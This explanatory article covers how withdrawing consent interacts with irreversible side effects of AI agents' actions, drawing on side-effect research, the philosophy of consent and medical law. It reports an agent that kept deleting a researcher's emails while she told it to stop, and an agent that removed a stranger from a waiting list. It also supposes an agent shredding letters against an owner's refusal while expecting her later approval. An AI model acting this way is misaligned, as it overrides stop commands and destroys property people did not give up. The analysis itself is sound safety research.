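# Withdrawal of consent and irreversible side effects of AI actions

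## Background: harm limits, consent and irreversible effects

An AI agent is a program or robot that acts towards a goal, for example by moving objects, buying and selling, sending messages, or editing and deleting files. Many of these actions affect people other than the one who set the goal. Those people can consent to effects that the agent would otherwise have to avoid, and they can later change their minds. AI safety researchers have studied the unwanted effects of agents' actions since the mid-2010s, and moral philosophers have written about consent for much longer. Both subjects are relevant when a person withdraws a permission that the agent has already used to do something irreversible.

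Suppose several housemates share a storeroom, and one of them asks an AI agent to clear it. Some of the contents belong to another housemate, Bea. She lets the agent move her boxes, sell her chair and shred her old letters, but she may later change her mind about any of these.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room and knocks over a vase standing on the shortest path. This happens because the reward gives vases no weight, not because the robot has malfunctioned. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot might break. The paper suggests that designers usually want something closer to "perform task X subject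 to common-sense constraints on the environment."

Some tasks cannot be done without destroying something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) notes that a robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Similarly, emptying the storeroom requires taking Bea's boxes off their shelf, but it does not require shredding her letters, because moving them to a drawer in her bedroom would clear the shelf equally well.

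Whether a side effect matters depends partly on what people think of it. Amodei and colleagues remark that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Zhang, Durfee and Singh are stricter in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their safe agent changes only those features of its surroundings that its user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it asks about others. It has one user, who both sets the task and grants the permissions. In the storeroom example, these roles belong to different people, because the housemate who wants the space has no right to give away Bea's letters.

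### The harm limit

A harm limit is a ceiling on the harm an agent may cause one particular person, which gains to others cannot offset. Written as a constraint on the agent's choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_i(\pi) \le L_i \;\text{ for every person } i$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and R is the expected task reward under that policy. H_i is the expected harm to person i (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up), and L_i is that person's ceiling. This is the standard form of a constrained Markov decision process, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines as an ordinary decision problem plus a list of cost functions, each with a bound on its accumulated cost. The harm limit gives each person their own cost function and bound.

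Measuring harm also requires a baseline. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses a default utility, the level of welfare treated as normal in the situation, and counts only a shortfall below it as harm. In the paper's tipping example, any tip of $20 or more counts as zero harm, no matter how much better a larger tip would be. For Bea, the natural default is having her belongings as she left them.

Many proposals use a weighted sum in place of a ceiling. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe agents that share a toolshed, where one agent can hold up the rest by keeping a tool long after it has finished with it. Their remedy is to add the expected welfare of each of the others, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's reward. Such an agent may return the tool, but it will keep it if its own gain is large enough. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes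 the general point that an agent maximising expected utility will accept more harm in return for an equal increase in benefit. If harm is given extra weight, the agent requires a larger benefit before it accepts the harm, but a large enough benefit is still sufficient. Under a ceiling, H_Bea must stay at or below L_Bea even if three other housemates badly want the shelf.

Krakovna and colleagues object that constraints are too rigid to serve as a general rule about side effects. A ban on ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, no matter how much anyone wanted it, because the eggs can't be unbroken. They prefer a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Consent loosens the constraint in another way. The limit stays the same, but the owner of the eggs may agree to have them broken.

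A second problem is that an optimiser uses up whatever harm the limit allows when a little more harm brings a little more reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that maximises an outcome while keeping its rate of harm within a limit, and proves that in its setting the best policy's rate of harm exactly equals that limit. This matters for how consent should enter the formula.

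### Consent as a waiver, and its withdrawal

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, opens with a man late for a flight who asks to borrow a car. By consenting, the owner temporarily waives the right that he not take it, and so releases him from an obligation he had a moment before. The effect of consent on a harm limit has the same shape. A waiver means that the permitted effect stops counting against the limit while consent stands. If W_i is the set of effects that person i currently permits, and h_i(e) is the expected harm to i from effect e, then

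$$H_i = \sum_{e \,\notin\, W_i} h_i(e)$$

Adding harms up like this is a simplification, since losing the chair might hurt more in a week when the letters are lost too. Suppose shredding the letters without Bea's permission would take H_Bea over her ceiling. Once she permits it, the shredding no longer counts toward the sum, and the agent may go ahead.

The waiver has to specify an effect, because raising Bea's harm limit L_Bea instead would also allow harms she never agreed to. If L_Bea rose by as much as the shredding would hurt her, an agent that causes as much harm as the limit allows could leave the letters intact and drag a wardrobe over her bicycle. The two methods give the same result if the shredding is the only harm considered.

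A waiver also lifts only the limits that protect the person who gives it. If some of the letters contain her sister's secrets, Bea's consent does not waive her sister's limit. Renzo similarly notes that taking the car may still be wrong all things considered, for instance because the owner's family will be stranded without it. AI agents can also affect complete strangers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents. In one of them, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place, a loss that the consent of the agent's own user could not have covered.

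Withdrawal, also called revocation, is when a person ends their consent. The effect they had consented to leaves W_i, and its harm counts towards H_i again. People keep this power because they still have the right to decide what happens to their bodies and belongings after consenting once. What withdrawal achieves depends on the effect.

### Four kinds of effect

| Kind | What can still happen afterwards | In the storeroom | What Bea gains by withdrawing late |
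|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Someone can bring back the earlier state | Her boxes stand in the hall | The boxes return to their shelf |
| Compensable | The earlier state is gone, but something else makes good the loss | A stranger has bought her chair | Money, or a chair like it |
| Irreversible | No means available to the agent or the people concerned restores the earlier state | Her letters are in shreds | Nothing that replaces the letters |
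| Continuing | The effect goes on until someone stops it | The chair's advert still shows her phone number | An end to further exposure |

The first three rows resemble a scheme in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts the software actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. The fourth class covers cases where recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Strictly speaking, selling the chair is also irreversible, because that particular chair is not coming back. The separate name is useful because the buyer's money can make up for the loss of a chair, but not for the loss of letters from someone who has died.

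Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the one doing the restoring can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even when these conditions are met, restoring the earlier state can destroy what people did in the meantime. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test, while a more careful merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. The same problem can arise in the storeroom if a housemate has parked a pram where Bea's boxes used to stand.

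The same action can also fall under different headings depending on who is present and what they have kept. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that one agent may be able to reverse what another cannot, so the table includes means available to the people concerned as well as to the agent. If Bea's brother has scans of the letters, their text survives the shredding. Raters disagree about such classifications in practice. When Sufi classified 148 software tools with the help of AI suggestions, his ratings matched the project's own draft labels for 75 of them. This was one co-author's assisted review, so it gives no general error rate, but it suggests that the name of an action is not enough to classify its effect.

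News reports can also leave it unclear whether an effect was irreversible. In early 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but it began clearing her inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But in its apology, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent described the messages as "bulk-trashed and archived", and users can normally recover archived messages.

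For robots, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes three tiers of reversibility, with examples close to Bea's. Moving a cup is reversible, rearranging furniture is partly reversible, and discarding items is irreversible and needs fresh human consent, whatever the robot's other indicators show.

Continuing effects fit badly on any scale that runs from easy to hard to undo, because part of the effect has already happened and part is still to come. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) comes closest to recognising them, with a "pausable" class alongside reversible, compensable and irreversible. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. Cutting off that access would have prevented further exposure, but it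 would not have recalled a password that someone had already copied.

### The commit point

The commit point is the last moment at which the agent can still withhold an action before its effect becomes irreversible. For the letters, it comes when the paper reaches the shredder's blades. The agent can still stop while carrying them downstairs or plugging in the machine.

Software often puts the commit point earlier than a user would guess. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that makes each change permanent before it reports back, so the standard rollback command has no open transaction left to cancel. A task can also pass several commit points, some well before the step the user has in mind. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report from a workshop of thirty experts, give the example of an agent that passes the user's address to a restaurant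 while booking a table, then moves on to a second restaurant when the booking fails. The user has no reservation yet, but the first restaurant has the address permanently. An early step can also limit what can follow. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that in workflows with many steps, the harm from a wrong action includes all the corrections it later rules out.

Jenkins and colleagues attribute part of the problem to an old assumption that consent is a single event. Existing systems assume that a person agrees, the action happens, and the consent is then complete. But an agent's task may run for days and pass through other agents and services, and a withdrawal halfway through may not reach all of them. If the storeroom agent has handed the letters to a collection firm's agent, Bea's withdrawal must also reach that agent before the van arrives.

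Even if her message arrives everywhere at once, a harder problem remains, because withdrawal restores the limit but not the earlier state. If Bea withdraws consent before the commit point, the shredding counts towards H_Bea again and the agent must leave the letters alone. After that point, the limit applies again but there are no letters left to protect. If the past shredding now counts, H_Bea exceeds L_Bea whatever the agent does next, and no policy can satisfy the constraint. If it does not count, her withdrawal has no effect on the agent's choices about the letters. Neither answer gives Bea what she would want from being able to change her mind, and the agent could have foreseen this before it switched on the shredder.

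### The storeroom in numbers

Putting figures on the case lets us compare ways the agent could behave. The figures are all invented rather than taken from a study of real households.

Shredding the letters is worth 10 units to the task. It harms Bea by 60 units if she would have withdrawn her consent, and does not harm her otherwise. At the outset, neither she nor the agent knows whether she would withdraw it, but there is a 20% chance that she eventually would. The probability that she has changed her mind is 10% after one day, 15% after two and 17.5% after three. Each day that the agent waits before shredding reduces the value to the task by 1 unit.

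The 10 and the 60 are on the same scale only for comparison. Under a harm limit, the housemate's gain of 10 still cannot offset any part of a loss that Bea has not waived.

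## Why consent can be withdrawn and what withdrawal changes

Bea can take back her permission at any time up to the commit point, and the agent must then leave the letters alone. This power needs explaining, because people cannot cancel every commitment at will. If she had promised to help a housemate move a sofa on Saturday, saying on Friday that she had changed her mind would not release her from the promise.

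In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty (2014) asks why consent does not bind people in the same way. In one of his examples, Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. In another, Bethany lets an acquaintance take a short cut across her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly suspects him of stealing her garden gnome. In both cases, going ahead would be wrong even though the other person knows that Alfred or Bethany will later say it would have been fine.

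Dougherty calls the principle behind these verdicts Present Dissent. Outside binding contracts, others must respect a person's refusal at the time of the action, even if that person consented earlier or will consent later. Earlier permission cannot outweigh the refusal, but other reasons can. For example, someone fleeing a violent mob may run across Bethany's lawn even if she objects.

### Explanations that fail

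The natural explanation is that the letters belong to Bea, so she decides what happens to them. Dougherty replies that she would also be deciding if the agent acted on what she said last week. People who keep a promise or carry out an old plan still have autonomy, the power to run their own lives. Autonomy therefore doesn't explain why Bea can withdraw consent unless there is a reason for her present decision to count for more than her past one.

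Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, contrasts two accounts of why autonomy matters. For Joel Feinberg, people are sovereign over their lives much as a state is over its territory. Since a sovereign can sign away its powers, people should be able to make their consent irrevocable. For Joseph Raz, being able to go on making choices is part of a good life, so the law has a reason to stop people from giving up that ability. Witmer-Rich argues that Raz's view fits the criminal law better, because courts normally uphold a person's present refusal over their earlier consent. But promises and loans also restrict later choices, so a follower of Raz has to say which restrictions do people more good than harm. This brings the argument close to Dougherty's, which compares the effects of general rules.

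Dougherty first rejects several other ideas. One is that the wrong lies in how it feels to have one's will overridden, but Bethany's refusal counts even if she is away and never learns that anyone crossed her lawn. Another is that people silently add "unless I change my mind" whenever they consent, but Alfred's friend would have to put the needle down even if Alfred had said outright that his consent was unconditional.

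A more ambitious proposal divides a life into person-stages, each with its own moral status. Monday's Alfred then has no more authority than Bethany over Alfred's ear on Tuesday, and only Tuesday's Alfred can consent to a piercing that day. This explains why the present refusal wins, but it would also make promises impossible. Alfred cannot make a promise that obliges Bethany to act, so if his stages were equally separate, Monday's Alfred could not oblige Tuesday's Alfred either. Consent to any act with lasting results, such as a tattoo, would also fail, because later stages would have to live with something they never agreed to. A defender might answer that the present stage has a special authority to speak for the whole person, but that would leave unexplained why it has that authority.

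### A rule with room for mistakes

Dougherty's own explanation compares rules rather than single acts. He asks whether people would be better served by Present Dissent or by an opposite rule, Initial Consent, under which consent would work like a promise and nobody could take it back.

Present Dissent is more flexible because it lets people act on what they learn over time, usually about the facts and often about what matters to them. Under Initial Consent, Alfred's nerves would not override his settled wish for an earring, and his friend could rely on the appointment. People can also get some of the effect of one rule under the other. Bethany could make her initial consent conditional on still feeling the same on the day. Alfred could promise not to back out under Present Dissent, or promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does.

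The comparison therefore depends on what happens when people neglect these precautions. Under Present Dissent, they may miss something they wanted, such as an operation, while under Initial Consent they may give someone permanent access to their home or body. Dougherty imagines Antonio, who is in love and tells his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes. If they broke up, Initial Consent would leave Antonio with no right to keep his ex out. Unwanted access seems the worse risk, but Dougherty concedes that this may not settle the matter, because nobody knows how careful people would become if they couldn't withdraw their consent.

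English and American courts once held that a wife could not retract the consent to sex that she supposedly gave by marrying. Witmer-Rich calls this the most notorious example of irrevocable consent in criminal law. The House of Lords rejected the rule in 1991, and no American jurisdiction still accepts it. The rule shows how much harm irrevocable consent can do, but not how often people would give it by mistake, since courts imposed it on every wife whether or not she meant to give it.

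Dougherty's second argument is about mistakes by the person who receives consent. Suppose Maria invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks, but changes her mind by the time they arrive. Under Initial Consent, Daniel could dispute whether her invitation was conditional, and both would be relying on hazy memories. Under Present Dissent, her "no" settles the question. Present Dissent is also easier to enforce, because a man who ignores a clear refusal cannot plausibly tell a court that he believed the woman was consenting. Under Initial Consent, he would only need to plausibly claim that he once had reason to think she had consented unconditionally.

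This argument applies less well to an agent clearing a storeroom. The agent can keep an exact log of what Bea wrote, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. It can also work while she is out, when it can check her old permission more easily than her present wishes. With bodily consent the reverse is usually true, since a surgeon or a lover is in the same room and can ask. The log still leaves some doubt, because "you can shred my old letters" doesn't make clear whether Bea meant to rule out changing her mind. But the case for Present Dissent rests more on flexibility here, which matters most for the letters because nothing Bea learns after they are shredded can help her keep them.

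Even if Present Dissent were better than all the rival rules, that would show only that it is useful. Dougherty acknowledges that he needs a wider moral theory to explain why people must follow useful rules. He mentions two, both controversial. Rule-consequentialism judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, and contractualism judges them by the rules people would choose under suitable conditions.

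### Contracts and disturbed states of mind

Dougherty makes an exception for contracts. A lease is a form of consent to the use of property, but a landlord who has signed one cannot evict the tenant on a whim. Dougherty's two grounds for Present Dissent explain the exception. The written terms leave little doubt about what the landlord agreed to. The tenant also relies heavily on the agreement, while the landlord loses relatively little by keeping to it. Contracts over a person's body or labour are different, because people have much more to lose if they cannot get out of them.

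Criminal law makes a similar exception for secured loans. Someone who borrows money to buy a car may agree that the lender can take the car if the payments stop. Even if the borrower objects when the lender comes for it, the earlier agreement is a defence to a charge of theft. According to Witmer-Rich, this is the only case in which criminal law lets earlier consent override a present refusal when the person is equally competent at both times. Bea has signed no such agreement, so she can still withdraw her permission to shred the letters.

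A further exception covers refusals that Dougherty calls ill-formed because the person is not in a fit state of mind to withdraw. The classic case is Odysseus, who tells his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. If the song drives him mad, his sailors may keep him tied. The boundary is hard to draw. In a variant by the philosopher Andy Egan, "Subtle Sirens" leave Odysseus calm and rational but make him want to spend his life listening to them. Dougherty thinks the sailors must then untie him, but when he put the case to a philosophy conference, the audience disagreed by 27 votes to 10.

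### Can anyone give up the power to withdraw?

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, begins with a real case that resembles the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. In a video from 2013, Jessica stands on a cliff, about to fall a hundred metres and swing into a canyon on a rope. She is terrified and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises not to, then pushes her and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day, "If I can't jump, you need to push me," and that she was glad afterwards that he had done it. Sun argues that Clayton still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent and could not have made it irrevocable beforehand.

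Sun's argument from informed consent starts with the premise that people need more information when a decision is harder to get out of. A shopper, for example, checks a sweater more carefully if the shop takes no returns. Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swinging and questioned friends about it, but she still would not have known how she would feel on the edge. Sun compares her with someone who agrees to wear a particular dress, unaltered, a year from now. That person may know everything about the dress but not what her body or taste will be like by then. Jessica's consent was therefore informed enough to permit a push until she withdrew it, but not informed enough to rule out withdrawal.

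This argument has some empirical support. Witmer-Rich quotes the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who says abundant data show that people are bad at predicting what they will want later in different circumstances. But the argument weakens as the person gains experience. Someone who has frozen on the same cliff ten times, and has been grateful for the push each time, knows a lot about how she will feel. Sun also recognises that the argument is an objection to consenting in ignorance, and that it applies to irrevocable consent only because such consent requires more knowledge than people usually have.

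Sun's argument from bodily integrity is meant to fill that gap. Following the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, she describes bodily integrity as the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. Autonomy gives priority to what people want when they are calm, and Jessica wanted the push when she was calm. Bodily integrity instead concerns what a person is experiencing through her body now. Sun holds that nobody has the authority to deprive their future self of the means to protect their bodily integrity.

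As evidence, Sun describes a woman who has asked her family to send her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal. When that happens, she begs them not to. Sun thinks the family should go ahead but would be right to feel guilty, because they have overridden a plea that mattered. If autonomy were all that mattered, the woman's pleas would carry little weight, because she has lost control of herself. Sun similarly argues that if a person signs a request for euthanasia in case of dementia and then, once demented, wants to live, it would be seriously wrong to carry out the request.

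Readers who don't share Sun's reaction to the guilty family will find this argument less persuasive, since people can feel guilty without having wronged anyone. The example also suggests only that a disturbed person's refusal always counts for something, not that others must always stop, since the danger to her may count for more.

Sun limits her thesis to high-stakes consent over the body, where acting without consent would be a serious wrong. She sets aside consent over property, which she thinks can sometimes be irrevocable without any problem. Her example is a gift, which the giver cannot reclaim at will. Her argument from bodily integrity therefore does not apply to Bea's case. Sun does not discuss a case like Bea's, but her argument from informed consent might extend to it if the letters matter enough, since Bea may not know how much she will miss them.

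### The patient who begs the surgeon to stop

Dougherty and Sun disagree most directly about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, then finds the pain and fear unbearable and asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because the patient's disturbed state makes the refusal ill-formed. Sun regards carrying on as a violation. She gives the example of a person who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and later becomes too frightened to continue. If her partner ignores her, he rapes her, and the more frightened she is, the worse the violation.

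Sun attributes to Dougherty the view that pain and fear are an "alien cause" which undermines the patient's autonomy. In Dougherty's penultimate draft, the phrase describes the song of the Subtle Sirens, and in that case he sides with the refusal. He claims only that the surgery patient's mind may be too disturbed by pain and fear to withdraw consent. The two still disagree, because Dougherty sets a standard of soundness for both consent and refusal, whereas Sun sets a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it.

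Her reason is that acting on someone's body without valid consent wrongs them, while holding back after they have consented usually does not. This is convincing when holding back is safe. If Bea sends the agent a furious message telling it to leave her letters alone, the agent should not try to work out whether she is too upset to mean it. If it obeys and she later regrets the message, the housemates lose some shelf space for a few days, but if it wrongly ignores her, the letters are destroyed. The surgeon's position is harder because simply stopping the operation may endanger a patient with an open wound. The surgeon cannot decide what to do then from Sun's asymmetry alone.

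### Approval after the fact

Jessica's later gratitude might seem to supply the consent that was missing when Clayton pushed her. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent given after an act can justify it just as earlier consent can. On his account, to consent is to "not mind" what someone does, in the sense of giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. A person can take that attitude before or after the act. For example, a graduate student cited one of Chwang's drafts and asked permission later. Chwang had no particular wish for the citation, but he didn't mind it and told the student so.

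Chwang distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside. You may be glad it happened and still demand payment for your soaked belongings, so gladness is not consent. Jessica's relief after the swing therefore does not show that she consented, even on Chwang's theory, because she would also have to give up any complaint against Clayton.

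Chwang defends his view by showing that the usual objections to it apply to earlier consent too. One objection is that lightning might strike the person before they can approve. He answers that earlier consent is also open to bad luck. For instance, someone might tamper with the evidence so that a surgeon wrongly believes a patient has agreed. If the surgeon's reasonable belief excuses the operation, a reasonable expectation of later approval should also excuse an action. His best example, from John Stuart Mill, is a passer-by who has no time to warn someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and grabs them instead, expecting that they won't mind.

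Sun replies with the example of a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and expressly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, an excellent judge of what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged the patient. She adds a version in which the patient is upset at first and stops minding only after years. On Chwang's theory, the surgeon would turn out to have done nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

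The nose case is a much stronger test of Chwang's theory than the bridge case, because the patient had time to answer and said no. His account describes well how a person may let a complaint go, but that can happen even if the act was never permissible. Chwang accepts that a present refusal outweighs later consent in sexual cases, but he treats sex as needing special rules. Criminal law is stricter and generally gives consent after the fact no effect. Witmer-Rich found a rare exception in Georgia in 1908, where a court overturned the conviction of a man who had ridden someone else's animal without permission and then paid the owner for it. The court stressed that this applied only to private wrongs over property.

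If an agent could rely on expected approval, it could shred Bea's letters against her instructions whenever it predicted that she would stop minding. It could even help change her mind by talking to her afterwards. Chwang excludes approval produced by bypassing a person's rational faculties, as in brainwashing, but that exclusion would not obviously cover ordinary reassurance. Treating Bea's refusal as decisive avoids both problems, because nothing the agent predicts or says to her later can turn it into permission.

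### What changes at the moment of withdrawal

Withdrawing consent ends permission for future acts but does not change whether earlier acts were permitted. Later regret does not make a permitted act wrong, just as later approval does not supply consent that was missing at the time. If Alfred consents to a friend piercing his ear and hates the earring a week later, the friend did nothing wrong.

European data protection law has the same structure. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. Withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of an organisation's earlier use of the data. The organisation must explain this before people consent, and must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. The campaign group noyb explains in *Your right to withdraw your consent (Article 7(3))* that the company must stop using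 the data as soon as the person withdraws, unless it has another legal basis, such as a contract or a legal obligation.

The harm limit can express this if the waiver depends on time. Let W_i(t) be the set of effects that person i permits at time t, and let t_e be the commit point of effect e. Then

$$H_i = \sum_{e \,:\, e \,\notin\, W_i(t_e)} h_i(e)$$

An effect counts towards the limit only if the agent lacked the person's permission at the effect's commit point. Suppose the agent shreds the letters on Tuesday and Bea loses 60 units. All 60 count if she withdrew consent on Monday, but none do if she withdraws it on Wednesday, although her loss is the same. This settles the earlier question of whether to count the past shredding. The limit is meant to prevent harm that the agent has no permission to cause, so withdrawing consent after the commit point does not put the agent in breach.

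When an effect continues over time, each further stretch of time has its own commit point. The advert that shows Bea's phone number may have been permissible all week, but each hour it stays up after she withdraws consent counts as a new effect without her consent.

When consent ends depends on what counts as withdrawing it. Some philosophers think consent is a state of mind, so Bea's permission ends as soon as she privately changes her mind. Others think consent requires communication, so her permission lasts until she tells someone. Sun adopts the communicative view for simplicity and says that her arguments would work on either. On the mental view, an agent that shreds the letters after Bea has silently changed her mind acts without permission, though it would be unfair to blame it for not knowing. The formula above has to use something the agent can observe, so we should read W_i(t) as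 what Bea has communicated. The agent can then comply with the limit and still destroy letters she no longer wants to lose, which is a reason to ask her again before the commit point.

### When stopping does harm

So far, withdrawing consent has meant that the other person simply stops. In medicine, that can be dangerous. In *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al.* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a patient who began to hyperventilate during her second cerebral angiogram, an examination of the blood vessels in the brain, and asked the doctors to stop. They later resumed, and the examination left her quadriplegic. She sued for battery and negligence, and her estate continued the case after her death.

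The court held that when a patient withdraws consent midway, doctors must stop unless stopping would seriously endanger the patient. They may continue if the patient gives informed consent again, which means they must first tell the patient about any significant change in the risks or in other circumstances that might affect the decision. The estate lost because the patient had given informed consent to the resumption. Once she had asked them to stop, though, the doctors could no longer rely on her original consent.

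*Hospitals can be sued for battery when patients say 'stop'*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports an American appeals court ruling that continuing treatment may be battery if the patient has clearly withdrawn consent and stopping is medically feasible. The court sent the case back to establish whether the patient had said "stop" and whether staff could have ended the examination sooner. Even a clear right to withdraw consent therefore leaves open how quickly someone can safely stop.

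These rulings suggest an answer to Dougherty's surgery case that does not depend on the patient's state of mind. The surgeon should stop cutting when the patient asks and then do only what is needed to leave the patient safe, such as closing the wound. If the surgeon finishes the whole operation because the patient seems too frightened to decide, the justification is the patient's state of mind rather than danger.

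Bone-marrow donation is a harder case because withdrawal can endanger someone else. Before many transplants, doctors use chemotherapy or radiation to destroy the recipient's marrow so that the donor's cells can replace it. If the donor withdraws after this irreversible step but before any marrow is taken, the recipient may die.

The exception in *Ciarlariello* doesn't cover a donor who backs out after doctors have begun to destroy the recipient's marrow, since it protects only the patient who withdraws. Dougherty does allow other people's safety to outweigh a refusal, but his example is running across a lawn, and taking marrow from an unwilling person is far more intrusive. His account of promises is more helpful. He holds that people who break a promise not to withdraw consent do wrong, but that others must still respect their refusal. A donor who backs out this late may therefore do something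 terrible to the recipient, but the surgeon still has no permission to operate. Any safeguard has to come earlier, so doctors should make sure that the donor understands the consequences and is still willing before they begin to destroy the recipient's marrow.

### Bea's boxes, chair and letters

If Bea withdraws her consent while her boxes are in the hall, the agent did nothing wrong by moving them there. But she had also agreed to let the boxes stay in the hall, and that permission has now ended. The agent should put them back or ask her where else they can go, rather than just stop work and leave them there.

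The effect of Bea withdrawing her consent to sell the chair depends on how far the sale has gone. While the chair is only advertised, she can withdraw and the agent must take the advert down. Once a buyer has paid and taken the chair away, it is no longer hers, so her permission no longer matters. Between those stages, the agent may have accepted an offer on her behalf while the chair is still in the storeroom. If that created a binding contract, the case falls under Dougherty's exception and the buyer may have a claim to the chair, whatever Bea now wants. In practice, the commit point of the sale may therefore be the message that accepts the offer, before anyone touches the chair.

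Bea's consent to shredding the letters gives nobody else anything, so there is no buyer with a claim against her if she changes her mind. Even if she had promised the housemates not to back out, the agent would not have permission to shred the letters once she refused, although she might then owe the housemates something. If the agent has already shredded half the letters, her withdrawal protects the other half.

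The agent can also act in a way that makes Bea's withdrawal harm someone else, as the doctors do when they prepare the marrow recipient. Suppose it cancels a housemate's rented storage unit as soon as Bea agrees to free the shelf. If she then changes her mind, he will have nowhere to store his belongings. That would not entitle the agent to shred the letters, but it could pressure Bea to allow it. The agent can avoid this by keeping the storage unit until the shelf is empty.

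## How the reversibility of an effect is measured

To treat Bea's boxes, chair and letters differently, the agent has to estimate beforehand how hard each effect would be to undo. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, score a state of the world by what the agent could still do from it. Researchers working on software agents have recently sorted the tools an agent can call into classes instead, with reading a file in one class and deleting it in another. State scores are more exact, but tool classes are much easier to apply because they don't require a model of the whole situation.

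### Reachability of the starting state

The simplest state score is how easily the agent can get back to where it started. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The maximum means the agent takes the best route. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline, here the state with Bea's letters on their shelf. The formulas stay the same once she has withdrawn consent, but choosing a baseline becomes harder.

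The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs the same penalty as breaking one, and an agent that has shredded one of Bea's letters has no further reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues showed this fault in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into squares. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The push to the right also counts as irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the other side of it, so the exact starting state is never restored. Both pushes therefore receive the full penalty, and the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box with every baseline they tried.

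### Relative reachability

Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to reach later, and averages how much harder the agent has made each one to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

S is the set of all states. The max with 0 means that only losses count, so making one state easier to reach cannot offset making another harder to reach.

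Suppose Bea's letters can be in place, moved or shredded. From either of the first two states the agent can reach any other state in one step, and from the shredded state it can reach nothing else. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From in place | From moved | From shredded |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Moved | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Shredded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

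Moving the letters lowers the reachability of "in place" from 1 to 0.9 and lowers nothing else, so it scores 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033. Shredding them lowers the reachability of "in place" by 1 and of "moved" by 0.9, so it scores 1.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.633. If γ were 1, moving would score 0 and shredding about 0.667, because only irreversible losses would count.

The agent multiplies the score by a weight β and subtracts the result from its reward. At β = 20, the penalty for shredding is 12.7 units, which is more than the 10 units shredding is worth to the task, while the penalty for moving is only 0.7. But if the shelf were worth 20 units, the agent would shred the letters.

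In the box gridworld, agents with this penalty took the longer route and kept the box out of the corner. Two other gridworlds mainly tested the choice of baseline. With some baselines, the agent took a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt or put a rescued vase back where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each penalty in each gridworld, so their results show how well a penalty can work with the best value of β. A designer who cannot practice the task beforehand may not find that value.

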